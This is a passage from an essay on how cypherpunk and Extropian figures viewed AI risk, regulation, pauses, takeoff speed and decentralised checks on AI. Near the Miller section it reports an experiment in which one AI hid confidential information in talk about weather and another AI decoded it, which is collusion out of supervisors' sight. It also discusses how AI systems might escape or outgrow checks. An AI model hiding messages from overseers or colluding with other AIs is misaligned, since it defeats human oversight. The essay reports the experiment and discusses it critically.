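Brian Atkins had predicted that there would be no "Turing Police", the force that keeps AIs in check in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, within the next 20 years. Later on 2 October, Finney was less sure. He thought superhuman AI could easily take longer than that, and expected progress to be gradual. Companies would use each improvement commercially, so the public would be discussing the dangers long before any machine became superhuman. If people worried more about those dangers than they valued the opportunities, governments might well restrict research. Finney did not say here whether he wanted such restrictions. He turned out to be right about the commercial use and the public debate.

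Finney was openly hostile to Bill Joy's call for people to give up developing AI and nanotechnology. Joy, a computer scientist at Sun Microsystems, later launched JXTA, software that helped programmers build networks without a central server. In *Relinquish JXTA*, Finney (2001) accused him of contradicting himself, because anyone could use JXTA for the research Joy wanted to stop. Finney argued that, to be consistent, Joy should have let society limit JXTA's use, perhaps by making users vote before some of them could run a program. He thought Joy hadn't done this because nobody wants to work on something that others can easily switch off. He asked the list for AI or nanotechnology projects that would use JXTA and expose Joy as a hypocrite.

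The accusation was unfair, because Joy could consistently build general tools while wanting limits on particular uses, just as a steelmaker can support gun control. Finney's practical point was better, and cypherpunks soon made much the same complaint about Palladium, which Finney defended. His two positions are compatible if he cared mainly about consent, since he saw attestation as something people could choose to offer. This is a reasonable interpretation, but he may just have liked one technology more than the other.

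Finney wrote 33 posts for Overcoming Bias between 2006 and 2008 and later joined LessWrong, so he spent years among people who discussed AI risk constantly. The evidence for his opinions on AI comes mainly from his Extropian posts of 1996 to 2002, and he may have changed his mind afterwards. On LessWrong he is best remembered for writing about his own death. His doctor diagnosed him with ALS, which gradually paralyses the body, in August 2009. *Dying Outside, Part 2* (Finney, More and Alexander) reproduces a 2013 update in which he said he was programming perhaps 50 times more slowly than before. His project used the security features of modern processors for trusted computing. He died on 28 August 2014, and the Alcor foundation froze his body in the hope that someone could one day revive him.

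Governments had not taken up frontier AI in Finney's lifetime, so any claim about his view of chip controls or an AI pause is a guess. His attack on Joy is weak evidence that he would have opposed a pause, because he made it when he thought AI was far away, and people rarely accept restrictions to prevent a remote danger. His prediction of Turing Police is equally weak evidence that he would have supported a pause. There is much better evidence that he would have wanted AI companies to run servers that can prove to users how they handle private data, because he built such a server himself and was still working on trusted computing a year before he died. This doesn't show whether he would have accepted a government demanding the same proof from everyone who owns AI chips.

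## Perry Metzger, Robin Hanson and Mark Miller: why they oppose central control of AI

Unlike Finney, Perry Metzger and Robin Hanson have commented on recent plans to control advanced AI, and both oppose them. Mark Miller has helped to design an alternative. Metzger wants governments to punish people who misuse AI but otherwise leave it alone. Hanson thinks societies that block big changes usually do badly. Miller would rather have many AI systems that keep each other in check than one in charge.

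### Metzger: from writing code to lobbying

Metzger founded the Extropians' list but eventually stopped writing to it. In 2001 More wrote that Metzger had gone "cold turkey" and, as far as More could tell, made plenty of money. More hoped to lure him back for that year's Extropian conference. Metzger kept his politics, at least by his own description. CryptoCoinsNews quotes him calling himself a "Transhumanist Market Anarchist".

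In his 1996 farewell to the cypherpunks, Metzger complained about noise but also set out a strategy. He told subscribers to file lawsuits, start companies, write technical standards and, above all, write code. He wanted them to deploy cryptography themselves before the administration could act. He reminded them of a National Security Agency official whose nightmare was strong encryption in every $20 phone. Phil Karn had replied that this gave the group its design specification.

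Metzger now chairs the Alliance for the Future, a Washington non-profit that campaigns against restrictions on AI. According to its *About Us* page, he also runs an AI start-up, so he has a financial interest in the outcome. Another board member, Guillaume Verdon, helped found effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. Verdon's AI hardware company is called Extropic.

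In its launch manifesto, the Alliance for the Future compared AI to statistics or a programming language. It argued that almost every company will use AI, so an agency that licensed it would end up supervising the whole economy. The group's *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025), sent to the White House that March, argues that people misuse every technology and that governments normally punish the misuse. They ban drunk driving and stabbing, but people may still own cars and kitchen knives. If courts had held car makers responsible for drunk drivers and bank robbers' getaways, there might be no car industry.

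The Alliance adds that a country that holds back a technology eventually loses to one that doesn't. Its example is Japan, which largely shut out Western technology from 1603 until 1853, when an American naval expedition sailed into Edo Bay and the Japanese could not stop it. The group therefore opposes AI treaties and any restriction on open models, which anyone can download and run. It accepts export rules narrowly aimed at adversaries, which is more than most cypherpunks would have accepted for encryption.

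The comparison with cars is weaker than it looks because governments also license drivers, register vehicles and require working brakes before anyone has been hurt. Where a single misuse could kill thousands of people, as with nerve gas, they also restrict possession, because punishment comes too late and may not deter someone who expects to die. Even May made an exception for nuclear and biological weapons. A rule against misuse also works only if there is a person to blame. If an AI system does serious harm that nobody asked for, only the developer can be held responsible, and the Alliance does not want the law to penalise people for developing or distributing AI.

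The Alliance replies that no real evidence supports the extreme scenarios. It dismissed most AI safety research as "rigged experiments" without discussing any particular one. One version of this complaint is reasonable, since a model that researchers have deliberately tempted may behave differently in ordinary use. But staged tests can still be informative, as car crash tests are. The group also argued that people could only guess at the risks because AI was not yet widely deployed. Whether it was widely deployed was debatable in March 2025, but it plainly is now.

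Metzger made a more careful case under his own name in Alliance for the Future's *Congress Should Set One AI Standard Before It Is Too Late*. He asked readers to imagine states imposing broad rules on electricity in the months after Edison's first practical light bulb. Nobody knew enough about electrical safety to write good rules, and bad ones could have stopped electrification before it began. He expected Congress to pass AI laws once lawmakers had seen how AI affects society.

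Metzger wants to delay regulation until people understand AI, while Dai wants a long AI pause until people understand the questions AI raises. They disagree about which mistake is harder to undo. The Alliance says rules based on fear nearly halted the construction of American nuclear plants for half a century. That shows how long a bad rule can last, but Americans have always been able to change those rules and build more reactors, whereas the mistakes that worry Dai would leave nobody able or willing to correct them.

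### Asking Congress to overrule the states

In 2025 and 2026 the Alliance campaigned mainly for pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. On 28 May 2025 it sent Senate leaders a letter, signed by Metzger, asking the Senate to keep a provision in the House budget bill that would have temporarily stopped new AI-specific state laws from taking effect (Alliance for the Future, 2025). He wrote that more than a thousand AI bills were pending in the states. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1.

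In October the Alliance for the Future (2025) sent the White House science office six requests. It again asked for a single national framework, along with more government data for training AI and faster permits for data centres. Metzger's article on a single standard urged Congress to put pre-emption into the annual defence bill. By March 2026 the group had also joined a coalition led by Americans for Prosperity, a conservative campaign organisation. The group's *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption* accepts that somebody should govern AI and discusses only how. This is much milder than the manifesto, which called the other side "techno-nihilists".

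Metzger is a market anarchist, so it is odd that he wants the federal government to overrule the states on AI. He could answer that he wants as few restrictions as possible, and that one federal law could prevent hundreds of state laws. He also argues that small companies can't afford to comply with fifty sets of rules. The risk is that Congress later sets a strict national standard. A developer who dislikes California's rules can move to Texas, but would have to leave the country to avoid a national standard.

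His precedents don't help him much either. He praises the internet laws that Congress passed between 1996 and 1998, including the Telecommunications Act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The Telecommunications Act limited indecent material online, though the Supreme Court struck down most of those limits in 1997. The Copyright Act made it illegal to break copy protection, even for many people with harmless reasons. A cypherpunk of the time would more likely have cited both laws as reasons to keep Congress away from the internet.

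The Alliance has also moved far from the cypherpunks on surveillance. In its March 2025 comments, it looked forward to police using AI to search huge quantities of recorded video. It also recommended that the Pentagon's research agency fund open models and that the military prepare for wars between autonomous machines. The comments are unsigned, and the Alliance's chairman may not agree with everything in them. The group worries about government censorship of AI, but it has put far less effort into limiting police use of it.

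Hardware costs help explain Metzger's change of method. In 1996 a programmer could write encryption software at home and give it away before the government noticed. The Alliance's manifesto puts the hardware cost of training Llama 2, an open model from Meta, at tens of millions of dollars. A developer who needs that much hardware can't easily evade a government that wants to stop the work, so lobbying makes sense. Once the model is public, however, people can copy it as easily as they copied PGP, so the campaign for open models is the part of Metzger's current work that most resembles what he wanted in 1996.

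### Hanson and the price of a wiretap

May argued that the government could not stop encryption, while Hanson, who was never much of a cypherpunk, asked whether stopping it would be worth the money. In May 1993, a month after the government announced the Clipper chip and its key escrow scheme, Hanson (1993) estimated in *Can wiretaps remain cost-effective?* that the ability to tap an average phone line was worth less than twelve cents a month to police and spies, compared with an average phone bill of seventy dollars.

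The published version of Hanson's *Can Wiretaps Remain Cost Effective?* (1994) came out in December, just after Congress had passed a law requiring phone companies to keep their new digital networks easy to tap, with up to $500 million in compensation. The paper begins with what preserving wiretaps would cost.

| Cost | Estimate |
|---|---|
| A Clipper chip for every US phone line, compared with a fully private chip | $424 million |
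| Changes to phone networks | At most $300 million (FBI), or $2.5–5 billion in four years (phone industry) |
| A 1% rise in phone companies' costs if the rules slow down innovation | $1.6 billion a year |
| Foreign software sales at risk from export controls | $3–5 billion a year by 1997 |
| Lost privacy, if people value it at $1 a line | $141 million a year |

The benefits were harder to estimate. Supporters of wiretaps credited the FBI's taps from 1985 to 1991 with almost $300 million in fines, over $750 million in recovered money and $1.8 billion in prevented losses. After adjusting for other agencies, Hanson estimated the benefits at $1.2 billion a year. He seems to have counted the period as six years, and using seven brings the result closer to $1.1 billion. He distrusted the figure because it gave wiretaps full credit for every conviction and relied on the FBI's assessment of its own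 usefulness.

Hanson preferred to measure the value of wiretaps by what the police would be willing to pay for them. A buyer who would pay $100 for something that costs $60 gains $40 by buying it. American police spent $51.7 million on 904 wiretaps in 1993, and Hanson estimated the total at about $80 million including the spy agencies. If they would have paid twice as much on average, wiretaps were worth $80 million a year more than they cost, and if they would have paid six times as much, $400 million more. To justify $1.2 billion, the police would have to be willing to pay about 17 times the actual price, or $540 for each conversation they overheard.

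Hanson thought even six times was hard to believe, because the police had good substitutes for wiretaps, such as informants, hidden microphones and suspects' rubbish. Nine states did not allow their police to use wiretaps and another 29 had not used any in 1993, although the FBI called them essential. A rise of one part in 400 in phone costs would cancel a benefit of $400 million. He concluded that wiretaps were probably not worth preserving.

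Hanson did not want to forbid wiretaps. He compared them to the helicopters that police in Pasadena, California, used for some of their patrols. If helicopters doubled in price, it would be silly to make manufacturers sell them to the police at the old price. The city would decide whether it still wanted them. Hanson suggested that phone companies should likewise charge the police for each tap, perhaps with a tax to cover the costs to everybody else. May would have hated this proposal because it left the police free to listen as long as they paid.

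The method is weakest for rare disasters, and the dispute about AI is largely about an event of that kind. A police department's willingness to pay depends on its budget, and no department can afford to spend as much as the public would gain from preventing an attack that kills thousands. Hanson's answer was that nobody knew whether police budgets were too high or too low, and that anyone who did know should correct the budget. This works well enough for drugs and gambling, which accounted for about 80% of wiretaps. But the average value of 904 mostly routine taps is a poor guide to the value of one that might matter enormously.

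### Sudden takeoff and Hanson's timelines

Hanson debated this with Yudkowsky in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared. Yudkowsky defended the "foom" scenario, in which one AI improves itself so quickly that nobody can correct it afterwards, so all the safety work has to come first. Hanson thought this possible but much less likely than Yudkowsky did. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, he argued that most innovation consists of many small improvements with an occasional larger one. Locomotives, for example, have improved fairly smoothly since about 1800, and even the biggest jumps were a small part of the total improvement. Hanson expected AI to follow the same pattern.

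The size of the jumps in AI progress also affects how soon people should start to worry. If human-level AI is on average 200 years away but could arrive in a single jump, it has about a 0.5% chance of arriving next year, which Hanson agreed would justify working on safety immediately. If it needs thousands of small steps and researchers have taken only some of them, the chance for next year is practically zero. Hanson believed it would take many small steps and was at least a century away, perhaps several. He compared early work on AI safety to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war.

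Hanson remained calm as AI improved. In a 2024 debate with Liron Shapira, he put the chance of doom below 1%, while Shapira put it at around 50%, according to Shapira's *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira debate AI x-risk*. In 2026 a reader of Hanson's blog said he now seemed to expect advanced AI much sooner and asked what had changed his mind. Hanson had written about AIs already inheriting human values, which suggests a shift, but he had not given a new date.

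Progress since 2019 has made Hanson's forecast of a century look far too long, whatever he now believes. That weakens his advice to wait, which the forecast supported. He had said that AI would deserve a fair amount of effort once it took a concrete form, and by that standard it does now. His other prediction, that no project would leap far ahead of the rest, has held up better so far. In 2025 the Alliance was complaining that Chinese firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek might come to dominate open models, which suggests that no single American system had left everyone else behind.

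### Why Hanson opposes a pause

Hanson's case against an AI pause in 2026 did not rest on AI being far away. He argued from the history of large social and technological changes, roughly as follows:

1. Almost every big change of the last few centuries was unprecedented in some respect, and it probably did carry some risk of huge losses.
2. People who feared such changes often managed to block them in one region for a time, and on average those regions did badly.
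3. Anyone who wants to block another change therefore needs concrete reasons to think it is unusually dangerous.
4. AI is new in many ways, but most of them don't make it very different from earlier changes.

Some societies have blocked a change until outside pressure forced them to allow it, but Hanson knew of no case in which a committee had the power to pause a change until it looked safe and then let it go ahead. In his view, such bodies have usually just kept blocking. He also argued that a committee able to stop AI research everywhere would need frighteningly large powers, and that people would learn little during a pause because they learn about AI mostly by using it.

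We can't use history to estimate how often a change will kill everybody, because such a change would leave no historians. The historical argument shares this gap with Hanson's wiretap paper. The record does show that many frightening predictions were wrong, which is a good reason to ask for evidence but not to assume the risk is tiny.

Blocking a change in one region also differs from a global pause. Japan's isolation ended badly because Americans had kept building better ships. If every country stopped at once, as under the treaty Yudkowsky has proposed, no country would fall behind another. But Hanson's point about the committee then becomes stronger. Outside pressure ended the old bans, and no country would be outside a global one, so it would be harder to end if its managers turned out to be wrong.

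Hanson's claim about learning is easier to answer. If developers stopped training stronger models, researchers could still study the existing ones, and people could still use them. They would learn less about future systems but have more time to understand current ones. The philosophical work that Dai wants done does not require stronger models, unless AI turns out to be better at philosophy than people.

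Hanson's most unusual argument is that AIs are humanity's descendants. People make them from human writing, so they take on human habits and ideals, including some respect for their ancestors. He thinks people should be as indulgent towards them as towards later generations of humans, and expect them to be different, to disagree and to win conflicts with humans. He admits they might kill humans but doesn't think this is likely. Finney had written similarly of "mind children" in 2000.

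One reader who agreed that AIs were descendants pointed out that parents still don't let children drive until they are mature enough. This is a good objection because it accepts Hanson's comparison and still supports a delay. The comparison also leaves out why most parents can trust their children. Human children share their parents' biology and depend on them for years, whereas a machine may have learned from human texts how to sound respectful without caring about anybody. Hanson and his critics may also disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. If machines won every conflict with humans, many people who worry about AI would call that a catastrophe even if nobody died, whereas Hanson would see it as an ordinary change of generations.

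Hanson accepts some precautions. He would set up insurance for people who lose their jobs to AI, and use legal liability for harm to modestly discourage the worst outcomes. This resembles his plan for wiretaps, which would let the police wiretap as they liked if they paid for it.

But a company can't pay more in damages than it has. Suppose a firm worth $500 billion releases a system with a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the owners' expected loss is only $5 billion, so they bear a twentieth of the risk they create. The deposits in Dai's b-money had the same weakness. Compulsory insurance could make the firm pay for more of the risk in advance, but no insurer could cover the loss if the world ended.

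### Miller's many competing systems

Miller has spent much of his career on ways to let programs work together safely even when some may be malicious. He was the main designer of E, a programming language that gives each program only the powers it needs. On an ordinary computer, a photo editor can often read all of its user's files. In a system built on Miller's principle, it gets access to one photo and cannot even refer to the user's other files, so a malicious editor could ruin only that photo. Miller also worked on markets in which programs pay each other for services, and on smart contracts, which are agreements that software carries out automatically.

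Miller later applied these ideas to AI in *Gaming the Future*, a book he wrote with Christine Peterson, a co-founder of the Foresight Institute, and Allison Duettmann. Duettmann (2024) published a simplified version on LessWrong under the same title. In *What's at Stake in the Game?*, a recording about the book, the three presented trade built on cryptography as a way for people and AIs to cooperate securely without a central authority.

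*Welcome New Players*, the Foresight Institute's chapter on AI, opposes creating a "singleton", a single AI that dominates the world, because it would be dangerous even if its makers meant well. A nuclear-armed country that expects a rival to gain control of everything has a strong reason to attack first, whether or not the rival's AI would work. And philosophers have disagreed about values for thousands of years, so nobody knows which values to give a machine that can't be overruled.

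Miller and his co-authors point out that civilisation already solves problems no individual could, largely through voluntary exchange. They want to bring AIs into this arrangement one at a time, as specialists with limited powers. Their model is the US constitution, which gives each official limited authority and sets institutions against each other. In 1988 Drexler suggested that AI systems could control other AI systems in a similar way. On this view, people need not worry much about AI systems' goals if no system can steal or use force, because a system could then get more resources only by offering somebody something in return.

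The book also describes tools that would support this. Encrypted computation would let Alice train her AI model on Bob's data without showing him the model or seeing his data. Independent evaluators could check whether a model met agreed standards without learning how it worked. Programs could inspect each other's source code before making a deal, which would make their commitments more reliable. These tools closely resemble Finney's server, which let strangers verify what program it was running.

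The argument depends on computers that are very hard to break into, and the AI chapter starts by assuming that people already have them. Dai gave up on security work because he doubted that such computers were possible. His story of the fortress is another problem for Miller, because an AI can persuade someone to agree to a bad deal without breaking any rule. A LessWrong reader made the same point about the book, writing that voluntary exchange has been good for humans but not for orangutans, who are poor at taking part in human society. Humans also make systematic mistakes about what is good for them. Protecting them would require working out which trades really benefit them, which is a large part of the alignment problem that Miller hoped to avoid.

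Miller and his co-authors answer the point about the orangutans by arguing that people and AIs can both gain from trade even if the AIs are better at everything. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or plan 50 gardens in an hour, while Ann can write one report or plan two gardens. The AI gives up two reports for every garden it plans, and Ann gives up only half a report. If Ann plans gardens and sells each plan to the AI for one report, both are better off.

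This shows that Ann can make a useful trade, but not that she can live on it. If anyone can run another copy of the AI for $1 an hour, competition pushes the price of a garden plan down to two cents, and Ann earns four cents an hour. To live, she would need property or a share of what the machines produce. The book suggests that people could also strengthen themselves with AI and biotechnology. That might help, but people who didn't do so would still be in Ann's position.

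The checks also depend on AIs not joining forces against people. The chapter describes an experiment by de Witt and colleagues in which an AI had bad inside news about Microsoft that it was not supposed to reveal, but it was allowed to discuss the weather. When asked about investing in Microsoft, it mentioned clouds on the horizon, and another AI worked out the hidden warning and changed its investment advice. AIs that can hide messages from their human supervisors and read each other's source code might find it easier to trust each other than to trust people. Miller and his co-authors recognise this danger but offer no firm defence against it.

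They also don't fully answer the worry that one system might outgrow the rest. They acknowledge that voluntary cooperation could break down if a single participant became nearly as large as everyone else combined. A participant could grow that large without theft or violence, even if every trade were voluntary and profitable for both sides. If one system starts with a tenth of the world's AI capability and grows by 10% a month while the others grow by 5%, it will match all of them together in just under four years.

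The book proposes making a single all-purpose AI less useful than a market of specialists, so that nobody has much reason to build one, and adding physical defences in which many parties watch each other. If the specialists are better, the market will keep the largest system in check. Otherwise, somebody has to notice that one system is growing too fast and have the power to stop it. The other participants could refuse to trade with it, but Dai had already explained why boycotts fail against those who can manage alone. They could also use force together, but that would require much the same inspectors and police as a pause.

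Miller's plan works best if Hanson is right about takeoff. If progress comes in many small steps that competitors can copy, no system should stay ahead for long, and people would have time to fix the rules as problems appear. If Yudkowsky is right, the largest system could escape the checks before anyone finished building them.

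## Nick Szabo and Tim May: how seriously they took machine superintelligence

Metzger, Hanson and Miller all object to giving one authority power over AI. Nick Szabo and Tim May distrusted such authorities at least as much, but when they wrote about superintelligence, they mostly argued that it was far off or a confused idea. Whether superintelligence is a near danger is a separate question from whether states should control it. Someone who thinks the danger is remote has no reason to want controls, whatever they think of governments, so it may be unclear what they would want if the danger turned out to be close.

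### Szabo's contracts, money and forecasts

Szabo is a programmer with a strong interest in law. In *Smart Contracts* (1996), which he partly rewrote from an article in the Extropians' magazine, he noted that enforcing contracts has traditionally been a basic job of capitalist governments. He wanted software to do some of that job. A vending machine already does it crudely: it hands over a drink when someone pays, and breaking into it is more trouble than the coins are worth. A later version, in the journal *First Monday*, limits the idea to relationships that people can specify as an algorithm, which would allow a machine to check whether a payment arrived on Friday but not whether a portrait is a good likeness.

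Bit gold was Szabo's plan for money without a central bank. Users would solve hard computational puzzles, and a register spread over many computers would record who owned each solution. Solutions from different years would differ in value because computers keep getting faster, so dealers would bundle them into units of roughly equal value, which anybody could check. Szabo thought inflation was the most damaging weakness of every existing kind of money. He admitted that somebody with secretly better hardware could still flood the market with bit gold. Dai's b-money had the same problem.

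Szabo was willing to speculate about distant technology. In 1995, he, Eric Drexler and five other Extropians estimated when various inventions would arrive, according to Tabarrok (2023) in *A Double Feature on The Extropians*. Tabarrok's examples are indefinite lifespans and machines that eat asteroids and reproduce. Neither exists in 2026, so any earlier date Szabo gave was wrong, though a later one could still prove right. These forecasts are weak evidence of how he saw machine intelligence.

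### Many specialised programs instead of one general mind

Szabo published an essay called "The Singularity" on his blog in 2011. Friends of his had joined the movement around the idea, and he wrote that their vague hypotheticals had begun to annoy him. He accepted that computers help build better computers, as they had since the first compilers and circuit-design programs. But he thought the Singularity was incoherent and basically religious.

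One of Szabo's objections was that rapid growth always slows down eventually. The volume a civilisation can reach by spreading through space grows at most with the cube of time, so its computing power can't keep doubling for ever. A reader answered that physics allows so much computing that the limit hardly matters. Szabo replied that practical limits come much earlier. Transport performance had improved very slowly since the 1970s, and processor speeds had stopped keeping pace with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He was right about processor speeds, but AI developers got round the problem by running huge numbers of processors at once.

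Szabo's main argument was economic. Machines had taken over arithmetic, then logic, accounting and typesetting, one narrow task at a time, and he expected this to continue because a modern economy rewards extreme specialisation. Even if somebody built a general intelligence, he wrote, specialised machines would "soundly beat it in the marketplace".

In the discussion below the essay, Szabo gave a mathematical version of his argument. Some Singularity enthusiasts admired AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a perfectly general learner. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and the time needed by a time-limited version grows exponentially with the complexity of its surroundings. For example, a program that has to discover a 40-bit rule may have to try about 1.1 trillion possibilities if it starts with no information, but at most 1,024 if it was designed for this kind of problem and 30 of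 the bits are already built in. Szabo concluded that a general learner would be far too slow to compete.

Szabo also doubted that machines could learn much about the real world. He had worked with evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidate designs, test them and breed from the best. This works for electric circuits because computers can simulate them accurately, but most of life is much harder to simulate. After about 20 years of work, John Koza, a leading researcher in the field, had found roughly 20 useful inventions this way, largely in electronics. Evolving a better evolutionary algorithm would not solve this, since the only way to test one is to run it. Szabo therefore expected steady improvement rather than runaway growth.

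The market in 2026 is evidence against his view. Customers buy one general-purpose model to write software, prove theorems, translate and answer medical questions, instead of a separate program for each task. Specialised software is still in use. A calculator multiplies with far less computation than a language model, and forecasters use models built for weather. But a general model can use a calculator when it needs one. The reader who had disputed the physical limits saw this possibility in 2011. He pointed out that people are slow, inefficient generalists who can use tools they don't understand, and asked why a machine couldn't learn to do the same.

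Szabo answered that people are collections of special-purpose methods acquired from evolution, schools and jobs. Perhaps language models are too. If so, a large enough collection of narrow skills can do most of the work that people do, which is enough for the argument about AI risk. The mathematics doesn't support his view either, because it applies to a learner that assumes nothing about its surroundings. Modern models have some useful assumptions built into their design and learn from an enormous quantity of human writing. Szabo had considered human writing as a source and dismissed it, because he thought even Wikipedia was nearly meaningless to a computer.

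His point about simulation has held up better. He predicted that machines would improve most where a computer can accurately simulate the relevant part of the world. AI has advanced especially fast in mathematics and programming, where it can test an answer within seconds. Dai's doubt about whether AI will be any good at philosophy rests on much the same observation.

### How far Szabo disagreed with the people he criticised

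In the same discussion, Szabo predicted that specialised software would eventually do more than 99.999% of the intellectual work, leaving people to entertain and comfort each other in fields such as sport and nail salons. A reader objected that this sounded rather like what believers in a Singularity expected. Szabo insisted that the change would be gradual and that people would be all right because they would own the machines. He argued that horses owned nothing when engines took their jobs, whereas people could live on dividends, like the heirs to a trust fund.

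This depends on everybody owning enough shares, and on owners keeping control of their machines. Szabo thought people without shares could save up by polishing the shareholders' nails. He took control more seriously and called it the "wild card", since owners already lose control of computers with poor security. He thought the real threat was malicious software specialised in breaking into things. This led him to claim that computer security was the only question worth studying, a claim Dai challenged a year later.

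Szabo only partly dismissed the near-term danger. He rejected the idea of a sudden takeover by one general mind, but accepted that software might do nearly all the thinking and that its owners might lose control of it. If the specialised programs can copy themselves and break into other computers, it matters little whether anyone calls them a general intelligence.

Szabo seems to have written little on AI since. A reader later asked in a comment under the essay whether the advances of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had changed his mind, but Szabo did not reply there. He has no well-known essay from 2023 or later that revisits the argument, so it would be unfair to assume he still holds every part of it.

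### Tiny chances of enormous outcomes

In 2012 Szabo attacked the case for worrying about AI from another direction. His essay "Pascal's Scams" takes its name from Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven justifies believing in God. *[LINK] Nick Szabo*, a LessWrong thread from that August, quotes the opening. Szabo warned against movements that ask people to hope for or fear something very unlikely because the consequences would be huge. In the comments on his blog he confirmed that he meant believers in a Singularity. He included Hanson, which is odd because Hanson strongly doubted a sudden takeoff.

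Szabo's example is a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $1 billion. The expected value is $1 million, so a person who doesn't mind risk or delay should be willing to spend almost that much pursuing it. This reasoning works for a lottery with known odds, but Szabo thought a low probability estimate in real life nearly always reflects poor evidence. He had written in 2011 that a probability somebody guesses at 1% could almost as easily be 0.001%, or a millionth of 1%. For a $1 billion prize, the expected value would then be $10 million, $10,000 or $10.

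Uncertainty about the odds doesn't by itself justify ignoring a $1 billion prize. If the odds are equally likely to be 1% or a millionth of 1%, they average about 0.5%, and the chance is still worth $5 million. Szabo needs a reason to think that the estimates people hear are usually too high. One reason is that anybody can invent any number of disasters, and people who overestimate a danger are more likely to start a movement about it than people who underestimate it. A thousand movements could each ask for $900,000 to pursue a supposed 1 in 1,000 chance of $1 billion. If the true odds average 1 in 100,000, a donor who funds them all spends $900 million and can expect to get back $10 million. Szabo therefore wanted the people asking for money to carry the burden of proof.

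On LessWrong, one reader called the essay a terrible misrepresentation. The reader said that staff at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute thought the danger was "quite probable", had explicitly rejected arguments based on tiny probabilities, and did not ask for money on that basis. This is a good reply, and it has become stronger since, because Shapira's estimate of around 50% is not small, though it may be absurd.

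A critic in the thread answered that a probable danger didn't justify donating unless the institute was also likely to avert it. If there is a 10% chance that AI kills all eight billion people, and a one in a million chance that the institute makes the difference, its work saves 800 lives on average. If the institute's chance is one in a trillion, it saves less than a thousandth of a life. In 2012 nobody had good evidence for choosing between these numbers, so Szabo's complaint about poor information still applied to the donation even if the danger was large. One supporter said he gave the institute little chance of success, but that nobody else seemed to care about this risk. He expected more capable organisations to take over once the danger became widely known, and they have since taken up the problem, though it is far from solved.

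The critic's answer is much weaker against an AI pause. A government that can stop large training runs is far more likely to change the outcome than a small charity was in 2012. A sceptic who grants a 10% risk therefore has to show that a pause would fail or that the government enforcing it would be a greater danger.

Szabo has left no clear statement on that choice. He still generally distrusted central authorities in October 2019, when McCormack interviewed him for *Nick Szabo on Cypherpunks, Money and Bitcoin* (2019). Szabo remarked that each act of censorship turns its victim into a supporter of Bitcoin. They also discussed why "trusted third parties are security holes", meaning that any institution everyone has to rely on is a weak point that somebody can attack or misuse. An agency that licensed AI would be a trusted third party in this sense, so he would probably dislike it. That is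 an inference from his views on money and censorship, and he may see dangerous software differently.

### May's doubts about the timetable

May's opinion of the Singularity hardly changed between 1994 and 2011. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years. In July 1994, May told the cypherpunks that he and Vinge had discussed the Singularity at length, "thus delaying the arrival by some number of seconds". He had "deep doubts" about anything like Vinge's timetable. He thought that progress was slow and that researchers had not solved the basic conceptual problems, and he couldn't see who would pay for the long stretch before the work became profitable. He answered "Maybe. But only maybe" when another subscriber suggested 2050 instead.

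He also thought the idea was harmful because it distracted clever people from useful work. He argued that nobody who expected the Singularity on a particular day in 2016 would bother to design a chip with ten million transistors. May did agree with Vinge that, if the Singularity ever happened, the essential invention would be an artificially intelligent computer that could design a better successor. He compared the result to *The Forbin Project*, a film in which a defence computer takes control of the world, so he understood the scenario behind AI risk. His confidence about technology wasn't always justified. In the same message he said that quantum computing was "probably not real", and laboratories have since built working quantum computers.

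May returned to the subject in 2011, in two long comments under Szabo's essay. He recalled attending discussion groups on nanotechnology from 1992 to 1994 and writing an essay for the Extropians, in about 1993, called "Rapture of the Future". No public Extropian archive exists for that period. Nanotechnology mattered to his argument because he thought somebody had to pay for every advance unless a machine could build almost anything for free.

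May knew what chip factories cost from his years at Intel. One had cost less than $20 million around 1970 and cost more than $5 billion by the time he was writing. He mentioned a rule that the price doubles every two years, and wondered who would pay for a $20 billion factory. His figures imply a doubling about every five years, which gives the industry much more time to find customers. Manufacturers found them first among people buying phones and later among companies training AI. May also doubted that the average home would have 300 billion transistors by 2025. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 137 billion in its memory chips alone, so a household with two of them has nearly that many without counting any other chips.

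May thought software was an even bigger obstacle, since it was "grossly, grossly behind the hardware". He doubted that AIs would be designing better AIs, and so on, within 30 years (by 2041). He noted with some satisfaction that his friends in the Bay Area had predicted the opposite 20 years earlier and had been wrong. But his own forecast already looks poor, because AI systems now do a good deal of the work of building their successors.

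May conceded in 2011 that the consequences of machine superintelligence were "potentially bad", but he thought it was much too early to devote one's life to them. He compared the new institutes to founding a "Steam Age Institute" in 1800. In his view, anyone who wanted to shape powerful AI should become a leading contributor to the field instead of holding conferences. This advice fits the cypherpunks' preference for writing code, but it assumes that the people who build a technology will also make it safe, even though May had spent much of the 1990s warning about engineers who were building key escrow.

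These comments seem to be the last May wrote at any length about AI. His best-known late interview, from 2018, the year he died, is mainly about what had become of Bitcoin. He left no known opinion on an AI pause or chip controls, so there is no direct evidence of what he would have wanted governments to do if he had come to believe that superintelligence was near. He had made exceptions for nuclear and biological weapons, and he might have made one for superintelligence.

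When May wrote in *The Cyphernomicon* that "threats of force will fail", he was relying on people being untraceable, but chip factories are easy to trace. In comments from 2011, he estimated that about four companies still made the most advanced chips. Everyone knows where their factories are, and nobody can move a $5 billion factory out of reach of the police.

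## From export controls on encryption to controls on AI chips

The cypherpunks hoped people could hide from governments. Nobody can hide a chip factory that way, but the cypherpunks' reasons for hiding still matter, because a government can control chips only by monitoring who owns and uses them.

### Chaum's dossiers and Dai's question

In *Security Without Identification*, Chaum (1985) warned of a "dossier society". Organisations were exchanging records of ordinary purchases, and anyone who combined them could work out a person's habits, movements and friends. People who suspected this might change their behaviour even if nobody misused the files. Chaum promised in the article's subtitle to make Big Brother obsolete, and seven years later Finney described the cypherpunks' work in almost the same words.

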